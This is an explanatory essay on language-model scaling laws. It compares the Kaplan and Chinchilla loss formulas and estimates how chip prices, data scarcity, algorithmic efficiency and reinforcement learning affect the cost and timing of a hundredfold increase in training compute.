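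### Two formulas for a model's error

Both of the best-known scaling laws predict a language model's loss. A model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When a model had the best size for its compute, its loss L was close to

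> L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant of about 2.7e28 FLOP. The exponent determines how quickly the loss falls. A hundred times the compute multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.050), or 0.79, which is a fall of 21%.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with three terms:

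> L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because it couldn't always predict the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Together they make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a developer splits its compute between a larger model and more data so as to minimise the loss, both terms shrink at the same rate:

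> reducible loss ∝ C^(−0.154), where 0.154 = (0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28)

Each doubling of compute then cuts the reducible loss by 10%, and a hundredfold increase cuts it by 51%.

The 21% and the 51% are not directly comparable. The 2020 law has no floor, so its 21% is a fall in the whole loss, while the 51% applies only to the part above the floor. At Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, the three-term formula gives a well-proportioned model a loss of about 1.775, of which only 0.085 is above the floor. Cutting that 0.085 by 51% lowers the whole loss to 1.732, a fall of 2.4%, which is much smaller than the 2020 law's 21%.

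The 2020 law can't hold at this scale. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that it would eventually contradict their own formula for how much a model can learn from a given amount of data. They estimated that this would happen at around 8.6e23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4 used about 24 times that much, and the reference run would use 58,000 times as much.

The two teams also trained their models differently. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the earlier team used the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model, which made short training runs look less effective than they could have been. Most of the earlier team's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, many with under 100 million parameters.

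The 51% is uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the published charts, fitted the formula again and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their version has a floor of 1.82 and implies a compute exponent of 0.178, so a hundredfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by 56%, which is still fairly close to half.

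The absolute numbers are less reliable. With the corrected fit, a model at Grok 4's scale has a reducible loss of 0.047, and a hundredfold increase removes 0.026 of it. The standard error on the floor alone is 0.03. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla with about 5.8e23 FLOP, and the reference run is some 87,000 times larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local description of the data, because the slope can differ from one range to another.

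Kaplan and colleagues suggested that moving a model's loss even slightly closer to the floor might greatly improve what the model can do. The formulas predict only loss, so a forecaster needs another step to estimate abilities.

### Where money enters

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) added that step and put prices on the axis. OpenAI had reported benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3. Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, plotted the scores against each model's loss, and extended the trends with straight lines and S-curves. He then used one of the 2020 formulas to calculate how much compute each level of loss would require.

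He converted compute into dollars at a constant 2.4e17 FLOP per dollar, so $1 billion would buy 2.4e26 FLOP. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least a thousandfold increase in compute, to about that level. He thought developers would more likely than not reach such scores after a 100,000-fold to millionfold increase, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He lowered that cost estimate to between $1 billion and $10 billion after allowing for better software and five to ten years of cheaper hardware.

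The constant price proved too high for runs that grew gradually. Grok 4 used twice the compute of the $1 billion line and cost about $490 million, or roughly 1.0e18 FLOP per dollar. Finnveden had expected some improvement and listed several estimates of how fast hardware was getting cheaper.

Finnveden's assumed price may be too low for a sudden order. The reference run gets about 6.1e17 FLOP per dollar if it costs $82 billion. If the order itself raised the price by a factor of 2.8, the top of the range judged realistic for an urgent purchase, the run would get only 2.2e17 FLOP per dollar. The developer would then pay slightly more per operation than Finnveden assumed six years earlier.

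A developer that waits pays much less for a hundredfold increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year while compute grows fivefold. If both trends continued from Grok 4, a run of 5e28 FLOP would arrive in mid-2028 and cost about $18 billion, or 36 times Grok 4's cost for 100 times the compute.

To include a rising price in the extrapolation, divide the money by the price before applying the exponent:

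> reducible loss ∝ (money ÷ price)^(−0.154)

| Price multiple | Compute that 100 times the money buys | Fall in reducible loss | Delay if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 51% | none |
| 1.2 | 83 times | 49% | 1 month |
| 1.7 | 59 times | 47% | 4 months |
| 2 | 50 times | 45% | 5 months |
| 2.8 | 36 times | 42% | 8 months |

The delay is the time training compute takes to grow by the factor it falls short. If compute grew by a factor of only 2.6 a year, doubling the price of accelerators would cause a delay of nearly nine months instead of five.

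So a price increase that a developer can't afford barely changes a forecast of its model's error. Because error changes so little with compute, the developer also has a good reason to choose a smaller training run. In the earlier example with fixed supply, the full run costs $137 billion and cuts reducible loss by 51%, while a run half the size costs about $51 billion and cuts it by 45%.

### How long a hundredfold increase takes

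At a steady growth rate of g times a year, compute rises a hundredfold in ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years.

| Growth per year | What has grown at this rate | Time to 100 times | Date, starting from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | the largest language-model runs since 2020 | 2.9 years | mid-2028 |
| 3.3 times | the world's AI compute, 2022 to 2025 | 3.9 years | spring 2029 |
| 2.6 times | the world's AI compute, most recently | 4.8 years | spring 2030 |

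Training compute can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only if runs last longer, use chips more efficiently or take a larger share of the stock. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that a single frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way. If runs grow fivefold a year and the stock grows 2.6-fold, that share nearly doubles every year. It reaches 16% by the time runs have grown a hundredfold, which is more than OpenAI's share for all purposes at the end of 2025, and passes 100% in under six years.

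Growth would have to slow well before then, because other developers and paying customers also need chips. The 2.5% is a rough figure, and a run spread over more months would start from a smaller share. But each halving of the initial share would delay the limit by only about a year.

Longer training runs have also helped compute grow faster than the stock, and account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing replaced that source of growth, annual growth would drop from fivefold to about 2.9-fold, and a hundredfold increase would take 4.3 years.

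### Ten times as much data

The 51% assumes that the developer can find enough data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a model's size and its training data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should use about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Under the 2020 law, it would use about 29 times the parameters but only about 3.5 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 1.3e28 FLOP and 216 trillion tokens. Extending that estimate to the reference run gives about 20 trillion parameters and 420 trillion tokens, or 340 trillion tokens with the corrected fit.

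In 2020, Finnveden estimated that the largest public text dataset contained a little over a trillion tokens. He thought developers could plausibly get at least ten times more from the wider internet, books, video and private documents, though some of it would be of lower quality.

Epoch AI found that training datasets had recently grown by a factor of 2.7 a year. That pace would be enough for compute to grow fivefold a year, which requires about 2.2 times as much data each year. But Epoch AI expects good human-written text to become scarce, and thinks developers may have to rely more on images, video and synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training.

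In the worst case, a developer would find no new data and put the whole hundredfold increase into a larger model. Starting from a well-proportioned model with Grok 4's compute, reducible loss would then fall by 36% under the three-term formula, compared with 51% if the developer scaled model and data in balance. A balanced run could achieve the same 36% with only 18 times the compute. Such a data shortage would therefore reduce the gain more than a doubling of chip prices, which would still leave the developer with 50 times the compute. This estimate is pessimistic because the formula assumes that the model sees each token once, while developers can repeat good data to some extent.

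### Better algorithms instead of more chips

A scaling law describes one way of training. When researchers find a better way, a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same loss. For example, Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on over four times the data. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Under the corrected formula, a model with Chinchilla's proportions would have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

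Such gains can replace a lot of hardware. If the threefold annual improvement that Epoch AI assumes held at the scale of the reference run, a developer that waited a year would need 2.7 million H100s instead of 8.1 million for the same result, and the rent would fall from $82 billion to $27 billion at unchanged chip prices. Waiting two years would cut it to about $9 billion.

These savings are less certain than chip counts, partly because researchers usually measure efficiency on models far smaller than the reference run. Finnveden guessed in 2020 that methods could become 10 to 100 times more efficient within five years, or 1.6 to 2.5 times a year. A developer with better algorithms may also choose to train a better model rather than spend less, especially if its competitors have found the same methods.

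Algorithmic progress may depend on compute. Epoch AI cites some evidence that researchers need more compute to discover better methods, and argues that the most useful discoveries are those that let developers make good use of larger runs. If so, better algorithms can't fully make up for a shortage of chips, because a developer short of chips would also run fewer experiments.

### When compute goes elsewhere

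Neither formula covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. According to Epoch AI, until around September 2024 most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. Developers then found ways to use reinforcement learning at scale, and tripling the compute for later training became at least as useful as tripling it for pre-training. It also cost far less, because later training used so little compute to begin with.

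GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic and was short of time. Preparing the later stage for a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have meant working through more experiments and training problems than the schedule allowed. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, so a forecaster who equated progress with ever-larger training runs would have misjudged it.

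Pre-training still worked, but developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated the benefit of extra pre-training from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, and used the estimate to predict how GPT-4.5 should compare with GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4 and scored at least as well as predicted.

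Grok 4 is a less encouraging case. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. Whatever the reason, compute alone is a poor way to rank models from different companies.

Developers could scale up reinforcement learning only briefly before they needed large amounts of new hardware. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that they were scaling it up tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months, and further growth would then need that hardware. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls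 its largest training run ever, confirmed this.

Serving customers also competes with training, and it affects the size of model a developer wants. Because a smaller model is cheaper to run, a developer may train one with fewer parameters than the formula recommends and give it more data. If the reference run's model had a quarter of the recommended parameters and four times the tokens, its reducible loss would be about 10% higher, roughly the same increase as from halving the compute, but each answer would cost about a quarter as much. However, the run would need 1,700 trillion tokens instead of 420 trillion.

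Chips are also getting better at running models for customers. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The same amount of agent work therefore takes over 40% less computing power than it did a year earlier. In principle that frees hardware for training, but Epoch AI found in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, so customers will probably use up most of the gain.

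### Can other gains make up for slower compute growth?

Epoch AI's argument about lead times implies that compute growth will soon slow, but its report *AI in 2030* forecasts growth of four to five times a year until 2030, which would give the largest models 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025.

The second forecast looks hard to reconcile with its own figures for hardware. At those rates, compute takes 4.3 to 5 years to rise a thousandfold. Epoch AI expects installed capacity to grow by a factor of 2.3 a year, so if one training run uses 2.5% of that capacity at the start of the period, a run at the end would use 40% to 70%. If capacity grew at the more recent rate, a factor of 2.6 a year, the final share would be roughly 20% to 40%. Longer runs would reduce these shares somewhat, but one developer would still need an extraordinary share of the world's chips for one model.

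The record since 2024 partly supports those who expect other gains to compensate. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, even though the largest known training runs have grown more slowly than before. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. However, much of the extra progress came from expanding a training stage that started from almost nothing, and developers can do that only once.

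Algorithms would have to improve unusually fast to make up fully for slower growth in compute. Fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency multiply effective compute by 15 each year. If compute grew only 2.6 times a year, efficiency would have to improve 5.8 times a year to match that, close to the top of Epoch AI's range of two to six. If efficiency still tripled each year, effective compute would grow 7.8 times a year, and a hundredfold increase would take 2.2 years instead of 1.7. This seems the more likely outcome for a developer whose compute grows no faster than the world's chip supply. Its models would keep improving quickly, but more slowly than the old trend implied.
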